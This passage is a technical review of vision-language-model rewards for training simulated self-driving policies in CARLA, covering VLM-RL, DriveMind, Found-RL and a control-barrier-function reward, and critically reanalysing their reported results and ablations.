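REvolve's success rate varied more between seeds than VLM-RL's. Its mean of 0.83 and standard deviation of 0.24 fit only ten, ten and five successes, while VLM-RL's figures fit ten, nine and nine. So two of the three REvolve policies apparently completed every test route, and the third completed only half. VLM-RL may be more reliable from one training run to the next, but three runs are too few to tell.

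VLM-RL's collision speed in the tests was 0.02 km/h, compared with 1.53 for REvolve and 2.80 for LORD-Speed. The paper evidently counts drives without a collision as zeros, because it lists a collision speed of 0 for tests on empty roads, where nobody crashed. The figures therefore depend on how often a car crashed as well as how fast it was going, and are not typical impact speeds.

### The baselines that stood still

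Seven of the 13 baselines averaged less than 3 km/h in training and never completed a test route. These included every baseline whose reward relied on CLIP alone: VLM-SR, RoboCLIP, VLM-RM and LORD. Huang and colleagues had adapted some of these to driving. RoboCLIP, for example, normally gives one reward at the end of an episode, but they had it score every frame. VLM-RM used "a car" as its baseline sentence and "a car is driving safely" as its goal.

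Their low collision rates are not evidence of safety. LORD's car crashed in only 9.5 per cent of training episodes, but it travelled less than 5 metres per episode on average, about its own length. That is about one crash every 52 metres.

LORD hardly moves because it is rewarded for survival, and a car in CARLA, unlike one in highway-env, can collect that reward while almost standing still. Dividing LORD's average distance by its average speed gives about 220 seconds per episode, well over the 90-second limit for a stationary car. The policy may have learned to move briefly from time to time to reset the 90-second timer, but averages this small are too rough to prove it.

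Adding a speed reward to LORD got the car moving, as it had on the highway. LORD-Speed averaged 18.1 km/h in training and succeeded on 67 per cent of test routes. But it collided in 92 per cent of training episodes, the highest rate of any method.

Chen-SAC failed differently. Its car drove at about 20 km/h, but its training episodes ended after an average of 148 metres, and only 12 per cent of them contained a collision. The car was not stuck at that speed, and 148 metres is far short of 3,000, so most episodes must have ended because the car strayed more than 3 metres from the centre line.

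Besides the second sentence, VLM-RL has a target speed and three lane-keeping factors that LORD lacks, so comparing the two does not isolate the sentence's effect. LORD-Speed is a closer match, but it has no terms for lane position or heading.

### Removing one of the sentences

An ablation comes closer to isolating the effect of the second sentence. Huang and colleagues kept the rest of the reward unchanged and trained one version with only the negative goal and another with only the positive goal.

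| Version | Test success | Test route completion | Test speed (km/h) | Test collision speed (km/h) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both goals | 0.93 | 0.97 | 19.3 | 0.02 |
| Negative goal only | 0.77 | 0.90 | 19.2 | 0.94 |
| Positive goal only | 0.75 | 0.89 | 19.4 | 1.47 |
| Both goals, different policy image | 0.78 | 0.92 | 18.5 | 0.48 |

The gap was similar during training. The version with both goals completed 4.4 routes per episode and went nearly 6,000 steps between collisions. The single-goal versions completed about three routes and went 2,500 to 3,000 steps.

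LORD uses a negative goal and never completed a route. The negative-only version of VLM-RL, which puts that goal inside its product, had a success rate of 0.77. Adding the positive sentence raised it to 0.93. So most of the improvement over LORD came from the vehicle-state factors and the target speed, and a smaller part came from pairing the goals.

Even that smaller part is uncertain. In the last row, Huang and colleagues kept both sentences and changed only the policy's bird's-eye-view image, using CARLA's built-in version instead of their own. This lowered the success rate by about as much as removing a sentence did.

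Scale is also a problem, because the limits of −0.03 and 0 suit the difference between two similarities. A single CLIP similarity is usually well above 0, so the positive goal alone would reach the upper limit in nearly every frame and keep the target speed at its maximum. The negative goal alone would have the same effect if its score were 1 minus the similarity, as in LORD. If the score were the negated similarity, the target speed would stay at zero, but the trained car averaged 19.2 km/h.

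The paper gives no separate limits for the single-goal versions. If they used the original limits, both probably trained with a nearly constant target speed, which would explain why their results are so alike. The ablation would then show that a target speed that varies with the scene works better than a fixed one, but not that two sentences work better than one.

### Larger CLIP models

Huang and colleagues also tried four sizes of CLIP model, first by scoring the same side collision with each. The raw score from the smallest, ViT-B-32 (86 million parameters), stayed around −0.02 throughout, even during the crash. The score from the largest, ViT-bigG-14, dropped to −0.14 while the cars were in contact and recovered as they separated.

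The models clearly differ in what they can detect, but clipping removes most of this difference. The target speed is already zero when the raw score falls to −0.03, so a further drop to −0.14 has no effect.

Policies trained with the four models did not improve steadily with size:

- ViT-B-32 completed about as many routes and covered about as much distance as ViT-bigG-14, but drove much more slowly.
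- ViT-L-14 had the highest speed and the highest collision rate.
- ViT-H-14 had the lowest collision rate, but averaged only about 2 km/h.
- ViT-bigG-14 had a moderate collision rate and a good speed.

The speed command offers a simple explanation. A raw score that stays near −0.02 sets a constant target of about a third of top speed, which fits the slow driving with ViT-B-32. If ViT-H-14 gives most ordinary frames a raw score near or below −0.03, the car is told to stop. If ViT-L-14 gives them a score near 0, the car is told to drive at full speed regardless of traffic. Each model has its own typical range of scores, and limits that suit one may be badly wrong for another. The results may therefore reflect the limits as much as how well each model understands a scene.

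The ViT-B-32 result matters most for judging the method. In the example collision, this model gave the reward almost no information about danger, yet the policy trained with it completed about as many routes as the one trained with the best model. A well-chosen constant speed, combined with the lane factors and the loss of reward after a crash, may be enough to produce much of VLM-RL's performance.

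The direct test would be to keep the product, fix the target speed and leave out CLIP. Huang and colleagues did not run this test, but it would be easy now because they have published their code and, in September 2025, released the trained model weights.

### Other towns, heavier traffic and PPO

The team tested the policies from Town 2 in four other CARLA towns without further training, alongside the two strongest baselines.

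| Town | VLM-RL | ChatScene-SAC | REvolve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 2 (training) | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

VLM-RL had the highest success rate in every town except Town 4, where it tied with ChatScene-SAC. Town 4 has much longer routes, and VLM-RL's results there varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.28. REvolve's lower average in Town 2 depended on one bad run, but it fell much further behind VLM-RL in Towns 3, 4 and 5, which strengthens the evidence that VLM-RL outperforms it.

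Surprisingly, VLM-RL did better in Town 1 than in Town 2, where it trained. Lighter traffic may explain this. If the tests used 20 other cars in every town, a larger town would have fewer cars per kilometre of road. VLM-RL's average speed in Town 1 was 22.9 km/h, close to the 23.8 km/h it reached in Town 2 with no traffic.

Changing the number of cars in Town 2 produced the best evidence that CLIP's score affects how the policy drives.

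| Other cars | VLM-RL speed (km/h) | ChatScene-SAC speed | REvolve speed | VLM-RL success | ChatScene-SAC success | REvolve success |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 23.8 | 18.0 | 18.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 19.3 | 17.7 | 18.4 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 16.1 | 17.3 | 18.3 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

VLM-RL drove about a third slower in dense traffic than on empty roads, as it should if its reward sets a target speed that depends on the scene. The two baselines hardly changed speed. Queues alone would have slowed the baselines too, since they faced the same traffic. REvolve's reward, by contrast, has one preferred range of speeds for all conditions.

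Slowing down gave VLM-RL little advantage in completed routes. In dense traffic, its lead over ChatScene-SAC in success rate shrank to 0.03, about one drive in 30. Its collision speed was much lower, at 0.11 km/h compared with 2.71 for ChatScene-SAC and 3.53 for REvolve. Since the success rates were so close, gentler impacts probably explain much of the difference in collision speed.

The reward also worked with PPO, although less well than with SAC. The PPO version completed about 2.5 routes and drove about 1,000 metres per training episode, at around 15 km/h. The other policies trained with PPO completed fewer than one route and drove less than 300 metres.

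None of these tests included traffic lights, pedestrians or cyclists. The two sentences cover only roads and car crashes, so the raw score also stayed nearly flat in an example where the car left the road. When Huang and colleagues retrained VLM-RL for *DriveVLM-RL* in traffic with pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles, it succeeded on only 40 per cent of test routes.

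## DriveMind: goal sentences that change with the scene

VLM-RL scores every frame against the same two sentences, so its semantic score can miss dangers that neither sentence mentions. In Huang and colleagues' example of a car leaving the road, the score barely changed because the frames became less similar to both sentences. An engineer could add sentences about leaving the road and about cyclists, but would have to think of every danger in advance. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang and colleagues add that fixed sentences can't capture how a situation is developing, such as which way a pedestrian is moving.

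*DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that writes new goal sentences during training. A frozen CLIP model, the same size as VLM-RL's, still scores every frame. When a frame looks unfamiliar, a second, much smaller VLM writes two sentences for it. The "present" sentence describes the current hazard and serves as the negative goal, while the "ideal" sentence describes what should happen instead and serves as the positive goal. Until the first new pair arrives, the system uses a fixed pair such as "the car is about to crash" and "no collisions occur".

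### Deciding when a scene is new

The second model takes about three seconds to write a pair, which is too slow for every frame. DriveMind therefore keeps the CLIP vectors of earlier frames in a buffer B and gives each new frame a novelty score:

$$\Delta_t = \min_{v' \in \mathcal{B}} \lVert v_t - v' \rVert_2$$

DriveMind measures the distance from the frame's vector v_t to the nearest stored vector. If this distance exceeds a threshold δ, the small VLM writes a new pair. Otherwise the latest pair stays in use. For vectors of length 1, a threshold of 0.3 would mean that a frame counts as new when its cosine similarity to every stored frame is below 0.955.

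Wasif and colleagues set the threshold at a high quantile of the novelty scores from a warm-up period. About one step in 100 triggered a new pair, so a run of a million steps would use roughly 10,000 pairs.

Novelty is a poor measure of danger, because a harmless junction can look new and the frames just before a rear-end collision can look much like many earlier ones. Wasif and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed threshold may trigger too often in cluttered scenes and miss hazards that develop slowly.

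How badly DriveMind misses slow hazards depends on which frames enter the buffer. Suppose each frame's vector lies 0.01 from the previous one and the threshold is 0.3. If every frame enters the buffer, the novelty score never exceeds 0.01, no matter how far the scene drifts. If only the frames that trigger new sentences enter, the distance can build up until it crosses the threshold. The paper describes the first arrangement in its main text and the second in its appendix.

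Familiar scenes can cause a different error. Suppose the car meets a merging vehicle, then a cyclist, then another merging vehicle. The third scene may be close enough to the first that it doesn't trigger new sentences. DriveMind's algorithm always reuses the latest pair, so CLIP will then score the third scene against the sentences about the cyclist. DriveMind could avoid this by reusing the pair that belonged to the nearest stored frame.

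DriveVLM-RL, a later system from the VLM-RL team, uses a different trigger. An object detector checks the front camera for people, bicycles, motorcycles and animals. If it finds any, a larger VLM looks at several recent frames and writes a sentence describing the risk, which CLIP then compares with the latest frame. A pedestrian who approaches slowly can trigger this system, because the trigger depends on what is in the picture, not how much the picture has changed. But the trigger fires much more often, on about 11 per cent of frames in sparse scenes and 66 per cent in dense traffic. It also does not respond to conflicts between cars, which Huang and colleagues leave to the two fixed sentences.

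### Teaching a small model to write the sentences

DriveMind's second model, SmolVLM-256M, has 256 million parameters and learns from GPT-4o-mini, a larger commercial model. Given a bird's-eye-view image, GPT-4o-mini describes the scene, assesses the risk, summarizes what the driver should do, and writes the two sentences. SmolVLM learns to reproduce the whole answer, including the reasoning, a technique called chain-of-thought distillation. This happens one image at a time, while the driving policy is training.

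Wasif and colleagues give these examples:

| Situation | Present sentence | Ideal sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A car follows too closely | "Close tailgater risks rear-end crash." | "Slow gently and maintain safe gap." |
| A car merges without signalling | "Merging car enters lane, crash hazard." | "Slow down to safe following distance." |
| An oncoming car crosses the centre line | "Oncoming car drifts over centerline, crash risk." | "Brake and steer to safe shoulder." |

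DriveMind's sentences are more specific than VLM-RL's, but they may be harder to match with a picture using CLIP. The ideal sentences are instructions, and Baumli and colleagues got better results from descriptions. A still picture can't show whether a car is slowing gently. The example scenes also include a silver sedan and flashing brake lights, which would not appear in a top-down image that marks only object types. Wasif and colleagues argue that the detailed reasoning makes the reward more accurate, but they support this with examples, not measurements.

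Changing the sentences also makes the reward less consistent. The policy receives the bird's-eye-view image, the car's own motion and the next ten points of its route, but not the sentences, so two identical frames can earn different rewards for a reason the policy cannot detect. The replay buffer mixes these rewards. The paper gives the buffer's size as 100,000 records in one place and 50,000 in another, so at one new pair of sentences per 100 steps, the buffer would hold rewards based on 1,000 or 500 different pairs.

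New sentences also arrive late, because SmolVLM writes them in the background while the car keeps driving. A million training steps took about 56 hours, or 0.2 seconds per step, so a three-second delay lasts about 15 steps, and a sudden hazard may be over by then.

Wasif and colleagues average this delay over 100 steps, get 39 milliseconds per step, and conclude that the system could run in nearly real time. But the delay comes all at once, and a car at 19 km/h would travel 16 metres during it. The delay should matter only in training, though, because the finished policy doesn't need the sentences and chooses an action in about 4 milliseconds.

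### The four-part reward

DriveMind's reward at each step is

$$r_t = r_{\text{task}} + \rho_1\, r_{\text{speed}} f_{\text{center}} f_{\text{angle}} f_{\text{stability}} + \rho_2 \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\cos(v_t, u^I) - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(v_t, u^P)\right) + \lambda \cos\big(M(v_t, a_t),\, u^I\big)$$

- The task reward is for goals such as progress along the route.
- The second term multiplies the same four vehicle-state factors as VLM-RL.
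- The third, the semantic contrast, is VLM-RL's raw score with the new sentences. The ideal sentence's vector is u^I and the present sentence's is u^P.
- The fourth is a prediction. A small network M takes the current frame's vector and the car's action a_t, and predicts the next frame's vector. The reward rises with the predicted vector's similarity to the ideal sentence.

VLM-RL uses its semantic score to set a target speed inside the product. DriveMind adds its own score as a separate term, so moving into a safer-looking scene raises the reward directly, as in LORD.

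According to the paper, ρ₁ is much larger than ρ₂ so that the vehicle-state factors dominate, but both weights were 1 in the experiments. The factors still dominate because their product can reach 1, while the contrast averaged only 0.13 in Town 2. With the experiments' λ of 0.05, a predicted frame with a similarity of 0.25 to the ideal sentence adds 0.0125. The product would then supply about 88 per cent of the reward for a well-driven step, excluding the task reward.

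The prediction also extends only one step ahead, a limit that Wasif and colleagues acknowledge. At 25 decisions a second, which they consider feasible, a car at 19 km/h moves about 20 centimetres per step. The next picture will usually be almost the same as the current one, so the prediction term does little more than raise the weight on the ideal sentence from 0.50 to 0.55.

### What the product can veto

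As in VLM-RL, a single factor of 0 makes the whole product 0. The contrast and prediction rewards are separate terms, so a car that has drifted out of its lane can still receive them. A low reward also doesn't physically prevent the car from doing anything. Wasif and colleagues' description of the product as a hard safety veto is therefore too strong.

The speed factor is the only one that might respond to other traffic, because it compares the car's speed with a "context-appropriate" target. However, the paper gives no formula for that target.

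The veto can work against the sentences. In the example of the oncoming car, the ideal sentence favours steering onto the shoulder. That would reduce the lane-centre factor, perhaps to 0, and straying more than 3 metres from the centre line would end the episode. The product could fall by up to 1 point per step, far more than the contrast is likely to rise. The reward therefore encourages a policy to stay in its lane and brake, even when swerving would be safer.

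### Town 2 results and ablations

Wasif and colleagues trained DriveMind in CARLA's Town 2 for a million steps with each of three random seeds. They also trained versions with one part of the reward removed. The VLM-RL row below repeats the figures Huang and colleagues published.

| Version | Success | Route completion | Speed (km/h) | Collision speed (km/h) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DriveMind | 0.97 | 0.98 | 19.4 | 0.01 |
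| Without prediction | 0.87 | 0.92 | 19.2 | 0.02 |
| Without semantic contrast | 0.67 | 0.82 | 17.6 | 1.66 |
| Without vehicle-state factors | 0 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| VLM-RL | 0.93 | 0.97 | 19.3 | 0.02 |

If each policy drove ten test routes, as in the VLM-RL tests, DriveMind completed 29 of 30 drives and VLM-RL completed 28. A difference of one drive is almost no evidence of which is better.

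The collision speed is also hard to interpret. The paper reports 0.01 ± 0.07 km/h over three seeds, but three non-negative averages with a mean that small could not vary that much. The figures would fit 30 separate drives in which one car crashed at about 0.4 km/h and the other 29 counted as zero. DriveMind's collision rate was still around 0.75 at the end of training, where episodes are much longer.

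The ablations show that the large models alone could not teach the car to drive. Without the vehicle-state factors, the standstill failure returned, and the policy averaged 0.58 km/h and never completed a route, even though it still received the task reward. The contrast was positive on 88 per cent of Town 2 frames, so a car could usually earn that reward without moving.

With the factors but no contrast, the policy completed about 20 of 30 drives. The hand-written parts of the reward therefore account for most of DriveMind's success. (This version isn't entirely free of large models, because the small prediction term still uses the ideal sentence.)

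Adding the contrast raised the total from 20 to 29. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur only about 0.6 per cent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The evidence is weaker than that, because the 30 drives come from only three trained policies. Still, this result is the best sign in the paper that the semantic score helps once a car can already drive.

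The evidence for the prediction term is weaker. Removing it resulted in three fewer successful drives, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 35 per cent of the time. The term is also so small that it probably has little effect.

None of the ablations tests DriveMind's main new idea, the changing sentences. Such a test would need a version that keeps the starting pair of sentences throughout training. The closest available comparison is between VLM-RL, which uses fixed sentences, and DriveMind without prediction, which still changes them. DriveMind without prediction completed two fewer drives than VLM-RL. The systems differ in other ways, and a difference of two drives could easily be chance, but this comparison gives no evidence that changing the sentences improves driving.

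Tests in unfamiliar towns would be a better way to look for a benefit, since more of the scenes would be new. Wasif and colleagues describe tests in Towns 1, 3, 4 and 5 but report results only for Town 2.

### Scoring 10,000 dash-cam frames

Wasif and colleagues also checked whether the semantic contrast gives real traffic similar scores. They converted each of 10,000 frames from BDD100K, a collection of dash-cam recordings, into a top-down image of roads and vehicles.

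| | CARLA Town 2 | Dash-cam frames |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean score | 0.130 | 0.118 |
| Standard deviation | 0.080 | 0.085 |
| Frames with a positive score | 88.0% | 77.4% |
| Frames with a negative score | 12.0% | 22.6% |

They measured the difference between the two sets of scores in two ways. The Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, was 0.028. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, was 0.105. Wasif and colleagues consider both values low and conclude that the reward transfers well to real scenes.

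The distributions differ more than that suggests. The Wasserstein distance is about a third of the standard deviation in simulation, and the share of negative scores nearly doubled. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic almost equals the difference in the share of positive frames, so the gap between the cumulative distributions is near its widest at zero, below which a frame looks more like the hazard than the ideal.

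Even a perfect match would not show that the scores are right, because shuffling the 10,000 scores at random among the frames would leave every number in the table unchanged. A near-crash might then get the score of an empty road. Testing whether the reward scores frames correctly would require frames that people had labelled as safe or dangerous. The test's formula also compares every frame with the same two sentences, so the test probably does not evaluate the sentences SmolVLM writes.

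The test didn't involve any real driving either. The policy only chose one action for each frame, without moving the car. Converting the frames to top-down images also removed much of the visual difference between real traffic and a simulator, and made the scores depend on the conversion. Wasif and colleagues warn that sensor noise, hidden objects or conversion errors could corrupt the reward, and say the system still needs tests on real vehicles.

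## Found-RL and a barrier-function reward: adding speed and physical safety margins

A single picture of a road doesn't show how fast anything on it is moving. DriveMind rewrites the sentences that CLIP compares with the picture, but it doesn't give CLIP the car's speed. *Found-RL* (Qu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) adds the speed to the sentences. Yang, Feng and colleagues instead estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead and apply a rule from control theory to it. Their paper, *Physics-Informed Reward Framework for Vision-Language Driven Safe Autonomous Driving*, appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026.

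### A queue between the simulators and the model

Found-RL is a software platform for training driving policies in CARLA with help from large models. One of these, the billion-parameter VLM InternVL3-1B, suggests actions to the policy. It handles only 1.26 images a second when it processes them one at a time, so a million training steps would mean more than nine days of waiting.

Qu and colleagues run several simulators at once and put a queue between them and the model:

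1. After each step, a simulator sends a request containing the image, the car's speed and its route command. It labels the request with its own number and the step number, then carries on driving.
2. A separate server gathers requests from all the simulators until it has a full batch or a short time limit runs out. The model then processes the whole batch together.
3. The labels match each answer to the right step. The replay buffer stores the answer with the rest of the record, along with a flag that is 1 if the answer arrived.
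4. Training uses the model's feedback only where the flag is 1.

The policy therefore loses some guidance when an answer is late, but the delay never stops a simulator. VLM-RL's delayed scoring has a similar benefit, while DriveVLM-RL saves time by using its object detector to limit calls to the larger model.

### Scoring an action at a given speed

VLM-RL's semantic score depends on the scene around the car, while Found-RL's CLIP reward depends on what the car does in that scene, given its speed and the next command from its route planner.

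The sentences use four speed categories, from "The car is currently stopped" to "The car is driving at a high speed", and six commands, such as following the lane or turning left at the intersection. Each action pairs one of six descriptions of throttle and braking with one of five descriptions of steering. This gives 720 sentences, of which only 30 match the car's speed and command at any moment. The program turns CLIP's similarities to those 30 into probabilities:

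$$P(a \mid I, c) = \frac{\exp\big(\tau\,\text{sim}(I, T_{c,a})\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\tau\,\text{sim}(I, T_{c,a'})\big)}$$

I is the picture, c is the speed and command, and T_{c,a} is the sentence for action a. The constant τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best match.

The raw reward is the probability of the car's action minus that of the most likely alternative, or 0 if the result is negative. Near-synonyms don't count as alternatives, so the program never subtracts the probability of "braking hard" from that of "braking", although a higher probability for one still leaves less for the other. Suppose CLIP gives braking a probability of 0.45, braking hard 0.30, idling 0.15 and accelerating 0.02, all combined with going straight. A car that brakes gets 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30, and a car that accelerates gets 0.

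The program then subtracts the running average of this reward, divides by its standard deviation and limits the result to the range −1 to 1. With an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10, braking earns 1 and accelerating earns −1. If the policy improves until the average is 0.30, the same braking earns 0. The bonus stays near zero on average, so unlike LORD's, it gives the policy little reward for merely surviving.

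All 30 sentences share the same speed and command, so these matter only if they change which action best fits the picture. To teach CLIP how they do, Qu and colleagues trained it further on recorded drives by Roach and CARLA's autopilot. Their full set of recordings has about 1.37 million steps. The reward therefore measures how closely the car's action matches what these drivers would do. It has no negative goal, and the recordings leave out the moments just before each collision.

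The speed categories are also coarse. The highest starts at 4.5, evidently in metres per second, so the same sentence describes a car at 20 km/h and one at 60 km/h. The sentences leave out the speeds of other vehicles, so CLIP still can't use them to determine how fast a gap is closing. None of the published comparisons removes the speed or the command from the sentences, so there is no direct evidence of how much either helps.

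The program adds the CLIP bonus, multiplied by a weight, to a hand-written reward similar to Roach's. The hand-written reward already lowers the desired speed as the car approaches an obstacle.

### Advice that enters training apart from the reward

InternVL3-1B's suggested actions affect training without changing the reward. Qu and colleagues tried two ways of using them, both involving the critic, a network that estimates the return from an action.

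Value-margin regularisation (VMR) changes what the critic learns. If Q is the critic's estimate, o the observation, a the car's action and a_VLM the suggested one, VMR adds this term to the critic's training loss:

$$\big(Q(o, a_{\text{VLM}}) - Q(o, a) - \Delta\big)^2$$

The loss is smallest when the critic rates the suggestion exactly Δ above the car's own action. This target is the same whether or not the suggestion is good, and the loss lowers the rating of a suggestion that the critic already rates more than Δ higher. Qu and colleagues reduce the weight of this term over time so that the policy doesn't stay biased towards the model's advice.

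Advantage-weighted action guidance (AWAG) changes the policy directly by making the suggested action more likely, but only when the critic rates that action above the policy's own choice. The update is weighted by e^(A/2), where A is the difference between the two ratings, and the weight is capped at 20. A difference of 2 gives a weight of 2.7, and a difference of about 6 reaches the cap. How well this protects the policy from bad suggestions depends on the critic's accuracy, which is a problem early in training.

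### Found-RL's driving scores

Qu and colleagues compared these methods with SAC, TD3 and DrQ-v2, three standard algorithms that use a replay buffer. DrQ-v2 is designed for learning from images. They trained each policy with three random seeds. In the first benchmark, they trained the policies in four CARLA towns and tested them in six. In the second, called NoCrash, they trained the policies in Town 1 and tested them there and in Town 2, which was not used in training. The driving score is route completion multiplied by a penalty for infractions.

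| Method | Six towns: score | Success | Vehicle collisions per km | New town: score | Success | Vehicle collisions per km |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TD3 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 1.94 |
| SAC | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 2.44 |
| SAC with AWAG | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 2.38 |
| SAC with VMR | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 1.32 |
| DrQ-v2 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 1.27 |
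| DrQ-v2 with AWAG | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| DrQ-v2 with VMR | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 1.51 |
| DrQ-v2 with CLIP | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

VMR helped SAC a great deal, but SAC started from a very low level. CLIP's effect on DrQ-v2 was less consistent. In the six towns, the success rate rose from 0.38 to 0.57. In the new town, it fell from 0.77 to 0.71. The collision rate there also fell, by 0.54 per kilometre, but this is barely larger than the standard deviation of 0.51 between seeds.

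The headline score of 0.77 is also suspicious. Since the penalty can only lower the score, the average score can't exceed average route completion, which was 0.77. The two could be equal only if the car had almost no infractions on any route where it made progress, yet its average penalty factor was 0.90. In the other seven rows, the score is 0.02 to 0.06 below route completion. A similar gap would put the CLIP version at about 0.72, about the same as VMR.

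Another limitation is that the collision rates come from an easier task than driving in the ordinary simulator. The policy's top-down input leaves out poles, fences and vegetation, so Qu and colleagues let the car pass through them to avoid penalizing the policy for hitting something it can't detect.

The trained DrQ-v2 policy has 3.82 million parameters and makes about 500 decisions a second while driving, compared with about one for the VLMs. With VMR, the policy also scored higher in the six towns than InternVL3-1B, the VLM that guided its training (0.72 to 0.63). But InternVL3-1B did much better in both NoCrash towns, scoring 0.89 and 0.85 when it drove the car itself, compared with 0.70 and 0.64 for the policy.

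### What a control barrier function requires

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, added CLIP signals to a version of PPO with a safety constraint. In the hardest traffic they tested, the catastrophe rate fell from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent, but they found no evidence that the signals anticipated collisions.

A control barrier function gives a warning through calculation. The function h assigns a number to each state, which is at least 0 if the state is safe. As h gets closer to 0, the barrier condition allows it to fall only more and more slowly:

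$$\dot h \geq -\alpha h$$

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. *A Scalable Decentralized Event-Triggered Topology-Switching Protocol for Verifiable Safe Control* (2026) gives a more general definition that replaces αh with any continuous, increasing function of h that is 0 when h is 0. If h starts at 0 or above and the condition always holds, h never becomes negative.

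Following distance makes a simple example. Suppose a car should stay at least 2 metres behind the next vehicle, plus the distance it covers in one second. With a gap of d metres and a speed of v metres per second,

$$h = d - 2 - v$$

The gap changes at the speed of the vehicle ahead minus the car's own speed, and accelerating raises the required distance. If the car's acceleration is u, the condition becomes

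$$u \leq v_{\text{ahead}} - v + \alpha h$$

If the car is travelling at 8 metres per second (29 km/h), 14 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 6, then h is 4. With α = 0.25, u can be at most 6 − 8 + 1 = −1, so the car has to brake at at least 1 metre per second squared even though it still has 4 metres to spare. With α = 1, it could accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. With α = 10, the limit is 38, which is more than an ordinary car can reach, so the condition has no effect.

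If the vehicle ahead were stationary, the limit with α = 0.25 would be −7, which is very hard braking even on a dry road. On a wet road, there might be no action that satisfies the condition. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) addresses this problem, along with noise and changing control limits, and uses adaptive cruise control as its example.

### How the barrier enters the reward

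Yang and colleagues start with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for how hard a driver should accelerate or brake behind another vehicle. The barrier condition then limits this acceleration, and the limited value appears to set the car's desired speed. The control reward falls as the car deviates from that speed or drifts out of its lane. A separate distance reward subtracts 0.5 when the car gets too close to the vehicle ahead.

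This system uses CLIP in two ways. CLIP compares each top-down image with VLM-RL's clear-road and collision sentences to produce a semantic reward. It also locates vehicles in the image using the word "car", so that a program can estimate the distance to the one ahead. Estimating distance from an image would be useful where exact positions are unavailable, but it adds a source of error to the simulator tests, since CARLA could supply the distance exactly.

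In one example, several vehicles were close together and there was a risk of a rear-end collision. The semantic reward stayed at 0 and the distance reward at −0.5, while the control reward rose as the car slowed to a stop with a safe gap. The physical calculation therefore provided guidance that CLIP's score did not. In another example, the car drifted off the road with nothing ahead of it. The control reward fell first, and the semantic reward dropped sharply only once the car was far enough out of its lane to risk hitting something.

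The sensing distance is only 7 metres. A car braking at the framework's comfortable rate of 3 metres per second squared needs 4.4 metres to stop from 18.5 km/h, the average speed in the best dense-traffic test. From 30 km/h, it needs 11.6 metres, so a stationary vehicle would affect the reward too late for comfortable braking.

### When nearby vehicles appear or vanish

The list of nearby vehicles changes as traffic moves, which could make h jump. Yang and colleagues' Lemma 1 shows that h still changes smoothly if, whenever a vehicle enters or leaves the list, h has the same value with and without that vehicle and the slope of h is zero at that moment. *GCBF+* (2024), a paper on groups of robots, contains an almost identical proof.

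Theorem 1 uses this result to extend the safety guarantee to changing traffic. The proof divides time into stretches during which the list stays the same. The barrier condition keeps h at 0 or above within each stretch, and the lemma rules out a jump in h between stretches.

The following-distance formula above doesn't meet the lemma's conditions. If a vehicle first appears at 7 metres while the car is travelling at 8 metres per second, h is immediately 7 − 2 − 8 = −3. A suitable function must reduce each vehicle's influence smoothly to zero at the edge of the sensing range. This reduction makes sense only if a vehicle at the edge isn't yet dangerous, which is doubtful at 7 metres. The lemma also doesn't cover a vehicle that first appears well inside the range, for instance because CLIP failed to detect it earlier.

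More importantly, the theorem assumes that every action satisfies the barrier condition. A policy trained with Yang and colleagues' reward can choose actions that violate it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the policy's safety.

### Results with a tighter or looser barrier

Yang and colleagues trained their policies for a million steps in a small CARLA town and tested them on ten routes. They varied α in dense traffic with 40 other vehicles.

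| α | Speed (km/h) | Route completion | Success |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 18.0 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 18.5 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 17.6 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 17.7 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 17.9 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

At α = 10, the calculated acceleration was nearly the same as IDM's, so the barrier had practically no effect. The best setting raised success by 0.07 over α = 10 without slowing the car. But it was the best of four settings with a working barrier. Success across those four averaged 0.91, and the average gain of 0.04 is a more cautious estimate of the benefit.

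Most of the system's success evidently doesn't depend on the barrier. VLM-RL succeeded on 80% of its routes in Town 2 with the same number of other vehicles. If the small town here is also Town 2, as the similar total route length suggests, the system did better than VLM-RL even with the barrier inactive. IDM and the distance penalty are likely reasons.

### Rewarding a safety margin or enforcing it

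Adding a barrier term to the reward function lowers the reward for unsafe actions. The version of CBF-RL tested in *BarrierFormer* (2026), for example, adds 10 × min(h, 0) to the reward at each step. If breaking the safety margin brings h to −0.5, the penalty is 5 points. Breaking the margin can still increase the total reward if it gains more than 5 points elsewhere.

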